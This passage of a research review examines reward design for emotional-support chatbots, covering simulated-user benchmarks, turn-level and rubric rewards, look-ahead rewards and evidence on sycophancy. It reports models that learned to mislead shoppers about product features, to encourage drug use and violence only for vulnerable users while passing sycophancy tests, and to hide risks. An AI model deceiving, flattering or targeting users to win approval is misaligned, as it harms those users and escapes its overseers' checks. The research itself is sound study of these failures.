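Turn credit made the largest difference. With only the final score, the policy stopped improving after about 80 of the 250 training steps, and its average stayed below zero. Without centring, the policy started getting worse soon after its average reward turned positive, which is when the shared bonus would begin to reward every reply.

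These gaps are probably too large to be noise. Zhu and colleagues give only one result per version, but *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* reports that the EIBench scores of three separately trained RLVER policies had a standard deviation of only 0.57. The ablation is therefore good evidence that information about individual turns helps a policy learn from a limited number of rollouts. It does not show that terminal reward is too sparse to be useful, since training on the final score alone still gained 17.5 points and RLVER gained more on SAGE.

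Rewarding immediate improvement led to better final states here, as measured by the same test for all versions. This counts against the simplest worry about quick relief, which is that rewarding it makes conversations end worse. But as in RLVER, the final state is the sum of the changes after each reply, so relief at one turn lasts to the end unless a later reply undoes it. If few simulated users need a painful question before they can improve, rewarding immediate improvement will look harmless.

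Zhu and colleagues also tried weights of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The average score rose as $\alpha$ increased to between 10 and 15, then fell at 20. They suggest that the largest weight gave the turn-level changes too much influence. This is consistent with the invented dialogues, where reassurance starts to get a higher reward than the question at a weight between 15 and 20, but their results do not show whether the policy trained with a weight of 20 asked fewer questions.

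EIBench reports one measure of behaviour, the length of replies. Before training, the average reply grew from 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth. After training, the average peaked at 130 characters at the third turn and then fell. The higher scores therefore did not come simply from writing more, but length cannot distinguish soothing from exploration or challenge.

### A second simulator and human judges

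Most of the trained policy's improvement carried over from Qwen3-Max to a simulated user from another model family. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user, the policy averaged +16.6, compared with −23.7 before training. The largest drops from the Qwen3-Max results were in SUPPORT (9.1 points) and CHARM (8.2), which Zhu and colleagues attribute to different preferences for warmth and comfort. Soothing matters most in these scenes, so some of what the policy learned about soothing seems to have been specific to Qwen3-Max.

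The trained policy scored 28.7 on SAGE, up from 16.3 before training. The dual-loop paper reports a SAGE score of 53.87 for the same untrained model, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

Zhu and colleagues also asked 42 people to play the user. Each person talked with two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. Their 4,416 comparisons produced a ranking of 15 models, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from the Qwen3-Max simulator and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each correlation excludes the simulator's own model, because both tests favoured the model used as the simulator. For example, Qwen3-Max ranked third in its own test and eleventh in DeepSeek's.

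Part of this agreement comes from two weak models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which people and simulators all ranked at the bottom. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores fall to about 0.71 and 0.52. People particularly liked Google's Gemini models, whose replies often treated the problem as one to solve together with the user. This counted for less in the simulators' scores.

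The human comparisons did not include the CTC-GRPO policies, so they support EIBench only as a way to rank models that were not trained on its simulated user's scores. A policy trained for 250 steps to raise those scores might rank differently with people.

### Holding a limit under pressure

DEFENSE is the part of EIBench that comes closest to testing whether a model can challenge a user, since the model must refuse or disagree while the user pushes back. All 15 models scored below zero. The best scores were −2.4 for Qwen3-Max, which was judging itself, and −2.5 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average across EIBench but scored −14.6 on DEFENSE.

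In the conversations Zhu and colleagues sampled, some models repeated the rule rigidly and others gave long, polite replies that missed the user's concern. Both kinds of reply can uphold the rule and still leave the user angry, so these scores do not mean that the models gave in.

The published instructions, which Zhu and colleagues shortened and translated, contain no penalty for yielding. The simulated user receives its own profile, its current scores and the type of scene. The limits the model must keep are in a separate profile that only the model receives. The final score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, so DEFENSE measures how displeased the user is, not whether the model kept its limits.

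In one example scenario, Lin has fallen out with Sam and wants their mutual friend Wei to take her side and drop Sam from a weekend plan. The model plays Wei, who should not act on one side of the story and has promised not to reveal that Sam's mother is in hospital. Dropping Sam would give Lin what she wants, and revealing the secret may well soften her. Either action would break one of Wei's limits but could raise the score. Under her profile, Lin must not soften in the first three or four turns, whatever Wei says. This delays the benefit of yielding, but several turns remain in which yielding could raise the score.

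Training raised Qwen3-8B's DEFENSE score from −21.4 to +0.2. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer who demands a full refund 35 days after buying a product with a 14-day refund window. The untrained model repeats the policy in all three turns shown, and its conversation scores −0.81. The trained model acknowledges the frustration, asks what stopped working, and learns that the real problem is a missing feature. It then promises to request a fix and offers credit for the lost time, and its conversation scores +0.38.

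This is a good example of exploration making a refusal easier to accept, and it shows that centred credit does not always stop a model from asking questions. But in the turns shown, the trained model never tells the customer that a refund is impossible. Zhu and colleagues describe the credit offered to the customer as consistent with the policy, but the simulated user could not have checked this and would have responded just as well to an unauthorised promise.

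A policy can also improve on DEFENSE without practice in setting limits. In the dual-loop paper's tests, RLVER training, which used only support scenarios, raised Qwen3-8B's DEFENSE score from −21.4 to −2.55. Its SUPPORT score rose by only 9 points, to −34.27. It is unclear from the scores whether the policy learned to refuse more kindly or to please the user, including by giving in.

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models fixed scenes in which a user pushes for four turns, for example by demanding a false doctor's note or asking for encouragement to quit work and trade shares. Language-model coders recorded whether each model held its position or gave in, and separately how it did so. Their judgments of whether a model gave in agreed closely with Parikh's on 198 transcripts. Models gave in during 22% of conversations in the original three scenes and 34% in six later ones,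 and newer models generally gave in less.

Parikh gives separate figures on the later scenes for four developers whose models Zhu and colleagues also tested:

| Developer | Folded in Parikh's later scenes | DEFENSE score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | −14.6 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| xAI | 12% | −19.0 and −13.5 (Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning) |
| OpenAI | 38% | −9.5 (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 44% | −2.5 and −11.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) |

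Developers whose models gave in more often tend to have better DEFENSE scores, as one would expect if the simulated user rewards yielding. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only four developers, the scenes differ, and Parikh's percentages average over older and newer models. Parikh also found that Anthropic's models typically hold their position by naming the user's feeling, warning the user and offering an alternative, so a reply can be firm without being cold.

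A reward for holding limits would have to depend on what the model agreed to as well as how the user reacted. Kang and colleagues' test includes a check of the agreement, in which a program compares the final plan with both sides' private conditions and a judge looks for problems such as the agent claiming authority it does not have. Among conversations from 13 models that a language-model judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the agent's goal, 36% failed this check.

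## Changing what is rewarded as the conversation advances: SUPPORTER and evolving rubrics

A return, which adds up the rewards from one turn to the end, gives an early question some of the credit for relief that comes later. Another way to stop a policy from always soothing is to score each reply separately but change the criteria as the conversation advances. If the criteria reward sympathy at the first turn and useful suggestions at the eighth, the policy can learn both without estimating delayed effects. But someone has to decide what order the stages of support should follow.

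ESConv provides some evidence that the timing of support strategies matters. Liu and colleagues trained a small chatbot to choose a strategy before each reply, then compared it with a version that drew strategies at random in ESConv's overall proportions. People who talked with both preferred the first by 56% to 36%. It led by 54% to 37% on identifying their problem and by 48% to 27% on suggestions, but only by 47% to 39% on comfort, a gap that could easily be chance. This suggests that questions and advice depend more on timing than comfort does. However, the chatbot chose strategies from the whole conversation so far, so it may have won by responding better to the latest message rather than by following a sequence of stages.

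Some systems build conversation stages into the model's reasoning. The prompt in *PEER* (2025) lists different strategies for exploration, reassurance and action, and *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) retrieves counselling strategies to help the model reason about the stage before it replies. SUPPORTER and CARE, described below, instead change what is rewarded as the conversation advances.

### SUPPORTER's four rewards

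*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SUPPORTER, a chatbot designed to empathise first and then encourage more and more strongly. It is based on BlenderBot, a small chatbot, and learns from recorded ESConv conversations. Before each reply, the policy chooses twice among components that predict emotions or keywords, and the chosen components' output guides the wording.

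Two of the four rewards concern emotional support. An emotion classifier with 66% accuracy gives any text $x$ a positivity score $f(x)$. Let $y$ be the reply at turn $t$, $c_i$ the user's message at turn $i$, and $T_{\max} = 10$ the maximum number of turns. The conversation-level reward compares the reply with everything the user has written so far:

$$r_{\text{cES}} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{i}{T_{\max}}\right)\big(f(y) - f(c_i)\big)$$

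The turn-level reward is highest when the reply is as positive as the user's next message:

$$r_{\text{tES}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|f(y) - f(c_{t+1})\big|\right)$$

The other two rewards keep the reply coherent with the conversation before it and with the user's next message:

$$r_{\text{cDC}} = p_c\, e^{\,n_c/n - 1}, \qquad r_{\text{fDC}} = p_f\, e^{\,n_f/n - 1}$$

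Here $p_c$ and $p_f$ are two classifiers' estimates that the reply fits the earlier conversation and the next message. The reply has $n$ keywords, of which $n_c$ and $n_f$ are linked to keywords in those texts. If none are linked, the reward falls to about 37% of the classifier's estimate. The total is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{cES}} + r_{\text{tES}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{cDC}} + r_{\text{fDC}}$$

SUPPORTER's turn-level reward relies on the user's next message in the recorded conversation. Zhou and colleagues describe this reward as capturing the user's feedback, but the user was answering the human supporter, so the message cannot show how they would have reacted to SUPPORTER's reply. RAPO's simulated reaction may have other faults, but it does follow the reply being scored.

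### Encouragement by turn count

The conversation-level reward gives more weight to positivity as the conversation advances, because each reply is compared with more messages. One extra point of $f(y)$ adds 0.99 to the reward at turn 1, 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 9. At every turn, including the first, a more cheerful reply earns a higher conversation-level reward. Only the turn-level reward can counteract this, by favouring a subdued reply when the user's next message is subdued.

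That restraint weakens over time. Zhou and colleagues intend the match with the user's next message to matter more near the end of the conversation, but their formula reduces the match's weight to zero by turn 10.

Suppose every message from a user has a positivity of 0.1, so their mood never improves. The policy can choose a sympathetic reply with a score of 0.1 or a cheerful one with 0.8. Leaving out coherence, the weighted support rewards are:

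| Turn | Sympathetic reply | Cheerful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

At turn 6, the reward starts to favour cheerfulness even though the user feels no better. The support rewards also depend only on emotional tone, with no direct reward for asking a question, giving advice or disagreeing. The schedule therefore replaces sympathy with encouragement, which is also a form of soothing.

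One published conversation shows the risk. A parent who can't afford Christmas presents says that anything they made themselves would be bad. SUPPORTER acknowledges the feeling, then tells the parent they can be proud of being able to make presents, an ability they have just denied having. Zhou and colleagues present this as an example of encouragement increasing at the right pace.

### Removing SUPPORTER's rewards

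Zhou and colleagues removed the rewards in pairs, so their ablation does not separate the conversation-level part from the turn-level part. They also used the rewards themselves as test scores:

| Version | Conversation-level support | Turn-level support | Coherence with context | Coherence with next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.629 | 0.402 | 0.644 | 0.444 |
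| Without support rewards | 0.664 | 0.391 | 0.660 | 0.457 |
| Without coherence rewards | 0.707 | 0.401 | 0.652 | 0.448 |
| Full system | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 | 0.472 |

Training raised the rewarded scores, though the turn-level score barely changed. A chatbot can also get a high conversation-level score without giving good support. MoEL, an older empathetic chatbot, scored 0.658, but Zhou and colleagues note that it often repeated generic lines such as "I am glad I could help you".

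The researchers did not test a version with the same rewards but constant weights, which would have shown whether the schedule helped. SUPPORTER remained more positive than the other chatbots after turn 6, but positivity relative to the user's messages rose and then fell for all of them. Three crowdworkers who played users in 100 situations found SUPPORTER more supportive than Liu and colleagues' strategy-choosing chatbot, by 59.2% to 34.1%, but they did not compare it with a version trained without the support rewards.

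### Writing a new rubric for each turn

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward according to the content of the conversation instead of the turn number. Under their principle of evolving support priorities, the reward should follow what the user needs at that point. In their main example, a user first needs reassurance, then understanding and finally guidance, and a fixed rubric cannot adjust to these shifts.

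Their system, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), divides support into three dimensions. Affective empathy means recognising and validating feelings. Cognitive empathy means understanding the situation and helping the user see it more clearly or differently, which covers much of exploration and some challenge. Proactive empathy means strengthening the user's ability to act. Each rubric assigns the dimensions weights that add up to 1 and lists two to four criteria per dimension, each scored from 0 to 5.

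A separate model learns to write these rubrics before the policy's own training begins:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads dialogues from ESConv and another collection, MINT. For each selected turn, it sees the history, the supporter's actual reply and labels for the reply's strategies, and writes a rubric. Two other models check the results, leaving about 1,500 examples.
2. Qwen3-8B learns to write similar rubrics from the history alone.
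3. Annotators compare pairs of replies that strong language models wrote to the same history. Three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. This gives 2,800 preferences.
4. GRPO trains the rubric writer to produce rubrics that give the preferred reply a higher score.

For dimension $d$ with weight $w_d$ and $m_d$ criteria, let $s^+_{d,i}$ and $s^-_{d,i}$ be the scores of the preferred and rejected replies on criterion $i$. The main reward for the rubric writer is

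$$r_{\text{pref}} = \sum_d w_d\,\frac{1}{m_d}\sum_{i=1}^{m_d} \tanh\!\left(\frac{s^+_{d,i} - s^-_{d,i}}{0.7}\right)$$

A second reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, checks the order of the dimension weights. The dimension with the most strategies in the preferred reply should have the highest weight, and a dimension with none should not outweigh one that has some. Each violation lowers this reward by 0.5 from a maximum of 1. A third reward, with a coefficient of 0.3, checks the format.

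The rubric writer then stays fixed while the policy learns. At each turn it writes one rubric from the history, the policy writes six replies, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores them all against that rubric. With $s_{d,i}$ now the normalised score of a reply, its reward is

$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\frac{1}{m_d}\sum_{i=1}^{m_d} s_{d,i}$$

The user's reaction affects only the history used to write the next rubric, not this formula, so CARE's reward depends even less than RAPO's on what follows a reply.

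In the invented dialogues, the weights can decide which reply scores higher. Suppose the reassuring first reply scores 0.9 for affective empathy and 0.3 for both cognitive and proactive empathy, while the question about the manager scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 in the same order. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the reassurance totals 0.57 and the question 0.55. If the first two weights are swapped, the question totals 0.63 and the reassurance 0.48. CARE can therefore reward the question more highly without predicting the relief it will bring, but only if the rubric already gives more weight to cognitive empathy at the first turn.

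### The priorities CARE learned

On average, the rubric weights do not follow the full progression in Huang and colleagues' example. After step 2, cognitive empathy had the highest weight throughout the conversation. Preference training raised affective empathy above it in the early turns, and cognitive empathy regained the lead only around turn 8. Practice conversations last eight turns, so the policy trains almost entirely with rubrics that, on average, favour affective empathy. Proactive empathy has a low weight throughout, so the average weights never reach the example's guidance phase.

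ESConv's supporters followed a different order. They asked most of their questions early, and comforting strategies made up a fairly constant share of their messages throughout. The two orders differ in the opening turns, when a supporter is most likely to have to choose between soothing and exploring.

CARE's order comes partly from annotators who judged single replies to other people's problems. They may have preferred early comfort because users need it, or because a comforting reply looks kinder when annotators can't see what a question would have led to. If the second explanation is right, preference training has replaced the simulated user's bias towards quick relief with the same bias in the annotators.

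The priorities also depend on how messages are labelled. Huang and colleagues count ESConv's "Others" category, which includes greetings and thanks, as cognitive empathy. With that category included, 45% of supporters' messages are cognitive and 33% affective. Without it, the shares are 33% and 41%. The cognitive lead before preference training may therefore be partly due to this classification.

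Individual rubrics differ from the average. Proactive empathy gets the highest weight when a user complains about a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond, while affective empathy gets it when a parent takes their son's withdrawal as proof of their own failure. The reply to the parent disputes their self-blame and still gets nearly full marks, so a rubric that emphasizes feelings can also reward a gentle challenge.

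### Comparison with fixed rubrics

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of rubric and tested it on SAGE, the simulated-user test from RLVER, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge:

| Rubric used in training | Score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric writer before preference training | 28.2 | 10.7% | 62.0% |
| Six fixed criteria, changing weights | 41.6 | 1.3% | 41.3% |
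| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| Changing criteria and weights (CARE) | 91.4 | 72.3% | 2.0% |

Keeping the criteria fixed lowers performance by about 50 points, while keeping the weights fixed lowers it by about 27. Most of the benefit may therefore come from criteria written for the user's situation, which would help even if priorities never changed. None of these versions keeps both fixed, so the experiment lacks a fully fixed rubric.

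Equal weights are also a weak substitute for a good fixed set, since they give proactive empathy a third of the weight, whereas CARE gives it less. A fairer test would use CARE's average weights at every turn. Another would shuffle CARE's weights between turns, as Liu and colleagues shuffled strategies, to show whether their order helps.

The comparisons with earlier methods change even more variables at once, so they do not isolate the effect of changing priorities. CARE replaces RLVER's final emotion score with a judge's score for each reply, raising the SAGE result from 46.5 to 91.4. Replacing the reward in MICA, which mixes immediate and later progress, raises the result from 79.0 to 87.4. Both gains persist with Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.5 as judge. They show that a reward based on one reply at a time can produce better final states than a terminal reward, at least with simulated users.

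The size of the gain depends on how it is measured. On EMPA, which tracks a simulated user's progress through a whole conversation, CARE leads MICA by 95.8 to 52.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge, but by only 38.4 to 25.4 when GPT-5.5 is. CARE also takes its three dimensions from EMPA, so this test may favour it.

### Changes in the replies

Huang and colleagues labelled the strategies in the trained models' EMPA conversations, which gives unusually direct evidence of what a reward changed. MICA mostly paraphrased the user, while its CARE version asked more questions and offered more information, empowerment and reappraisal, which means offering another way to see a situation. The RLVER-based version moved from paraphrasing and advice towards reappraisal. Because reappraisal is a mild form of challenge, both versions shifted towards challenging the user a little more.

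The warmth scores support the same conclusion. On EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence, all three judges rated both CARE versions higher than MICA for psychological insight and lower for warmth. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, MICA scored 10.6 for warmth and its CARE version scored 8.2, below the untrained model's 9.7.

CARE therefore taught the policy to do more than soothe, despite its early emphasis on affective empathy. But its definition of cognitive empathy includes reframing, so a fixed rubric with the same definition might also have produced more reappraisal. The strategy results are broken down by model and by the user's emotion, not by turn, so they do not show whether the policy moved from reassurance to guidance as conversations advanced.

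Fifteen annotators with psychology backgrounds compared single replies in 50 conversations and preferred CARE's RLVER version. Ignoring ties, it received 51.5% of the choices, against 24.6% for RLVER and 23.9% for MICA. The annotators chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although the two are 32 points apart on SAGE.

### Users who need a different order

Liu and colleagues warned that supportive conversations cannot follow a fixed or linear order. For example, some of Wang and colleagues' simulated users want to be heard, while others want practical advice. A schedule based on turn count would make those who want advice wait and might push the others towards solutions they never wanted. CARE can adjust once the conversation reveals what a user wants, but these users may only hint at it.

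Adapting the reward to the user's apparent needs can also keep the policy offering comfort for too long. CARE's rubrics give more weight to affective empathy when the user expresses negative emotions. If the user in the invented soothing dialogue keeps sounding upset, the rubric may keep favouring comfort, leaving little reward for asking about the quarrel. SUPPORTER's schedule would change the reward even if the user still sounded upset, but only to favour a more cheerful reply.

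## Whether relief now predicts benefit later

The worry about immediate reward rests on the assumption that how people feel right after a reply poorly predicts how they will feel later. None of the systems described so far can be used to test this assumption, because their simulated users exist only until the conversation ends. Other research offers some evidence. Researchers have trained models with short-term and longer-term feedback in shopping, writing and personal advice, and psychologists have measured people's distress both right after a supportive conversation and two days later.

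### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers about products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. The customer asks some questions, then buys one product or none. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

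When models learned from preferences a judge gave at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and utility rose together when the judge instead gave its preferences after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the buyer's requirement.

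Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, who rated the two kinds of chatbot about equally at the end of the conversation. The difference appeared only when buyers learned what they had bought.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
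| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With the hindsight-trained chatbot, higher satisfaction at the end of the conversation correlated with better purchases, but with the other chatbot the correlation was not significant. How well satisfaction predicts benefit therefore depends on what the chatbot has learned to do. In emotional support, even if immediate relief predicts later benefit in ordinary conversations, the link may weaken once a policy has trained for hundreds of rounds to produce relief.

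Both are terminal rewards, and they differ only in whether the judge is shown what happened afterwards. RLVER's reward corresponds to the version without that information, which taught the shopping chatbot to mislead. Delaying the reward until the end of a conversation does not help if the harm occurs after the conversation is over.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two ways to value a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards, $s$ the actual state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the utility to expect from what the user then does. The two values are

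$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

$b$ is what the user believes about the world, and $P$ is the simulator's model of the world. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing $b$, since a customer who believes a television has 8K resolution expects to be happy with it. It can't raise the hindsight value this way, because the simulator infers the television's features without access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is wrong, because the chatbot cannot influence its errors.

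Emotional support only partly fits this argument. A simulator could determine whether the user's manager accepts an apology without using the conversation as input. But its prediction of how the user will feel the next day has to depend on the conversation, since the conversation is meant to change how the user feels. The policy's words would then directly affect the predicted outcome, and training could exploit the simulator's errors about what makes people feel better.

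### Looking ahead and asking questions

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, ran the comparison missing from RLFF-ESC's experiments, changing only how far ahead the reward looks. Their task was helping a simulated user write a document. Their reward for a reply $m$ after conversation history $h$ is an average over simulated continuations $f$:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f)\big]$$

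$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first term of $R$ measures how well the result meets the user's goal, such as how closely a document matches a reference article. The second penalizes the amount of text, and the third is a language model's score for qualities such as interactivity. $w$ limits how many turns ahead the simulation goes. When $w = 0$, the formula scores the reply without simulating any later turns.

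Wu and colleagues compared values of $w$ from 1 to 3 with three immediate rewards, including the $w = 0$ version. Looking ahead produced documents closer to the reference, with less text to read and higher interactivity. They considered two turns the best compromise between these gains and the computation needed for simulation. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can improve a policy when the rest of the reward stays the same.

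A coding example shows why. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, without saying how. One reply provides a program immediately but relies on several wrong guesses. Another asks which method the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge that scores immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher because it looks more complete. The look-ahead reward is much higher for the second, since the user's answers lead to a correct program. The question about the manager in the invented dialogues works the same way.

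A model trained on the coding task also asked for clarification more often on a test of reading comprehension in which some questions are ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. It also did so unnecessarily on 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%.

This increase doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the trained model was compared with an untrained model, not with one trained on an immediate reward. The interactivity score may also have rewarded questions directly. Wu and colleagues varied the horizon in one experiment and counted questions in another, so neither experiment shows how the number of questions changes with the horizon. Huang and colleagues' strategy labels for MICA and its CARE version come closer to showing this in emotional support, but the two rewards differ in criteria as well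 as horizon.

The length penalty also discourages questions less than RLFF-ESC's speed bonus does. It counts tokens, so a short question can be penalized less than a long draft based on a wrong guess. The speed bonus counts turns, so an extra exchange reduces it however short the exchange is.

In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction with the writing session by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, and between turns 6 and 9 ratings fell for the untrained model and rose for the trained assistant. One participant complained that the untrained model agreed with almost everything, and another praised the trained one for bringing up things they had never thought of. Some people therefore came to like a questioning assistant within a single session.

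But these questions were easy to answer. Choosing the tone of an article isn't painful in the way that recounting a quarrel can be, and the user has a better draft a few turns later. The training reward could also compare the result with a reference document, but no such reference exists for how a person should feel after a breakup.

### Training on approval

In an older experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, therapy-talk, users describe a problem such as a temptation to use drugs. Vulnerable users want encouragement to give in and reward the model for providing it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

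The model did not treat everyone this way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and still gave the others appropriate advice. The others preferred honest advice, so training on their approval reinforced it. Immediate approval therefore teaches a model to soothe users only as far as they approve of being soothed. Williams and colleagues expect that many real people in therapy-like conversations would also reward a model more for telling them a difficult truth than for validating behaviour they know is harmful.

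The targeting made the problem hard to detect. In the 2% case, training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Tests of emotional support that report an average could miss the same pattern. If the final scores of two of SAGE's 100 test users dropped from 80 to 0, the average would fall by only 1.6 points.

Therapy-talk differs greatly from the emotional support recorded in ESConv. Each therapy-talk conversation consists of one reply, and the vulnerable users seek approval for dangerous plans more than relief from distress. Williams and colleagues also built the preference for harmful encouragement into the simulation, so their experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are.

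Looking further ahead did not protect users in another task. In this task, a user who is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, asks for advice, acts, and then rates the model's later messages. In the simulation the harmful action leads to a good experience, and the model learned to omit the action's risks and nudge users towards it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. But it illustrates a problem for every look-ahead reward, because a longer horizon helps only if the simulated consequences resemble real ones.

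Exploratory runs with horizons of up to 10 steps were inconclusive. Training became unstable, and there was not much more harmful behaviour than with horizons of one or two steps. Williams and colleagues still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, because a model that can plan over many turns can also use them to influence a user.

### Comfort and reframing after a distressing film

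*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) compared comfort with reframing, a mild form of challenge, in an experiment with 89 close friends, partners and siblings of psychology students. Each participant watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it for five to ten minutes with the student who had recruited them.

The students followed one of four sets of instructions. They either showed empathy or stayed emotionally neutral, and they either offered a positive perspective or gave no opinion. The positive perspective included facts, such as the images' contribution to tougher laws, and reminders of the good that people do. Right after the conversation, participants rated how upset the film had made them. They did so again two days later, after watching it a second time.

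| Listener's response | Upset right after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness right after (1–7) | Perceived benefit two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing lowered distress both right after the conversation and two days later. On average, participants whose listener reframed the film rated their upset at 6.17 right after the conversation, compared with 7.10 for the others. Two days later, the ratings were 5.70 and 7.08. Comfort raised the average right after the conversation from 6.23 to 7.01 and had no significant effect two days later.

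In these results, relief right after the conversation was a good guide to relief later. The four kinds of listener ranked in the same order at both times by how upset participants felt, with reframing alone best and comfort alone worst. A reward for low distress immediately after the conversation would have favoured reframing. This contradicts the assumption behind the invented dialogues that soothing brings quick relief and the more demanding reply hurts at first.

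A reward based on how much people valued the conversation might have favoured comfort instead. Participants felt closer to a comforting listener, and two days later they tended to report more benefit from the conversation (an average of 4.51 compared with 3.96), though the difference in benefit was only marginally significant. The benefit questions asked whether the conversation had made them feel better, changed their perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Comfort had not measurably changed their perspective or produced a lasting fall in distress. Reframing had done both, but it had no significant effect on perceived benefit.

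What is measured may therefore matter as much as when it is measured. EIBench bases half of its final score on the relationship, and RLVER's emotion score partly reflects whether the user enjoys the conversation. Both could reward comfort that does not reduce distress. Giving closeness some weight is defensible, since feeling less alone is a benefit in itself, but developers should not treat it as recovery.

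An earlier experiment also supports this. In Lepore and colleagues' 2004 study, which Nils and Rimé describe, participants watched a distressing film and then talked to a challenging listener, talked to a supportive one, talked alone or did not talk. Only those who talked to the challenging listener recovered better than those who did not talk.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about exploration. Nils and Rimé gave all listeners the same questions to ask, including which part of the film was most shocking, so questioning did not differ between the groups. The reframing was also gentle. Nils and Rimé told listeners to insist that the participant's emotions were normal and legitimate, and no participant had to hear that they had misjudged their own conduct. Finally, a film about other people's suffering differs from a job loss or a breakup, in which the person has to live with the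 consequences.

### Flattering advice about a conflict

Advice about a quarrel is the harder case because a helpful reply may have to question what the user did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less often.

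People who talked with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If their quality ratings had been the reward, training would have favoured the flattering chatbot.

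The effect on willingness to repair was larger, at 1.45 points, when 804 other participants read a single reply to someone else's conflict. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The smaller effect in the live conversations probably better reflects how people respond to advice about their own lives.

The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the effect persisted when the replies had a neutral, machine-like tone and when participants were told that the reply came from an AI. This suggests that the harm came more from endorsing the user's actions than from a warm manner. A supporter could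 acknowledge that a quarrel was painful without saying the user was blameless.

An exploratory analysis in the 2025 paper suggests how flattery might reduce willingness to repair. The flattering chatbot less often mentioned the other person or considered their perspective. RLVER's published conversation about the interrupted presentation fits this description.

Cheng and colleagues measured ratings and intentions right after the conversation. Their experiments show that people can prefer a reply that makes them less willing to mend a conflict, but not how people behaved later. The live study also compared two chatbots, so part of the gap in willingness to apologise may exist because the less flattering one increased it. Repair is also not always a benefit, since a user who has done nothing wrong, or who is trying to leave a harmful relationship, may be better off not apologising.

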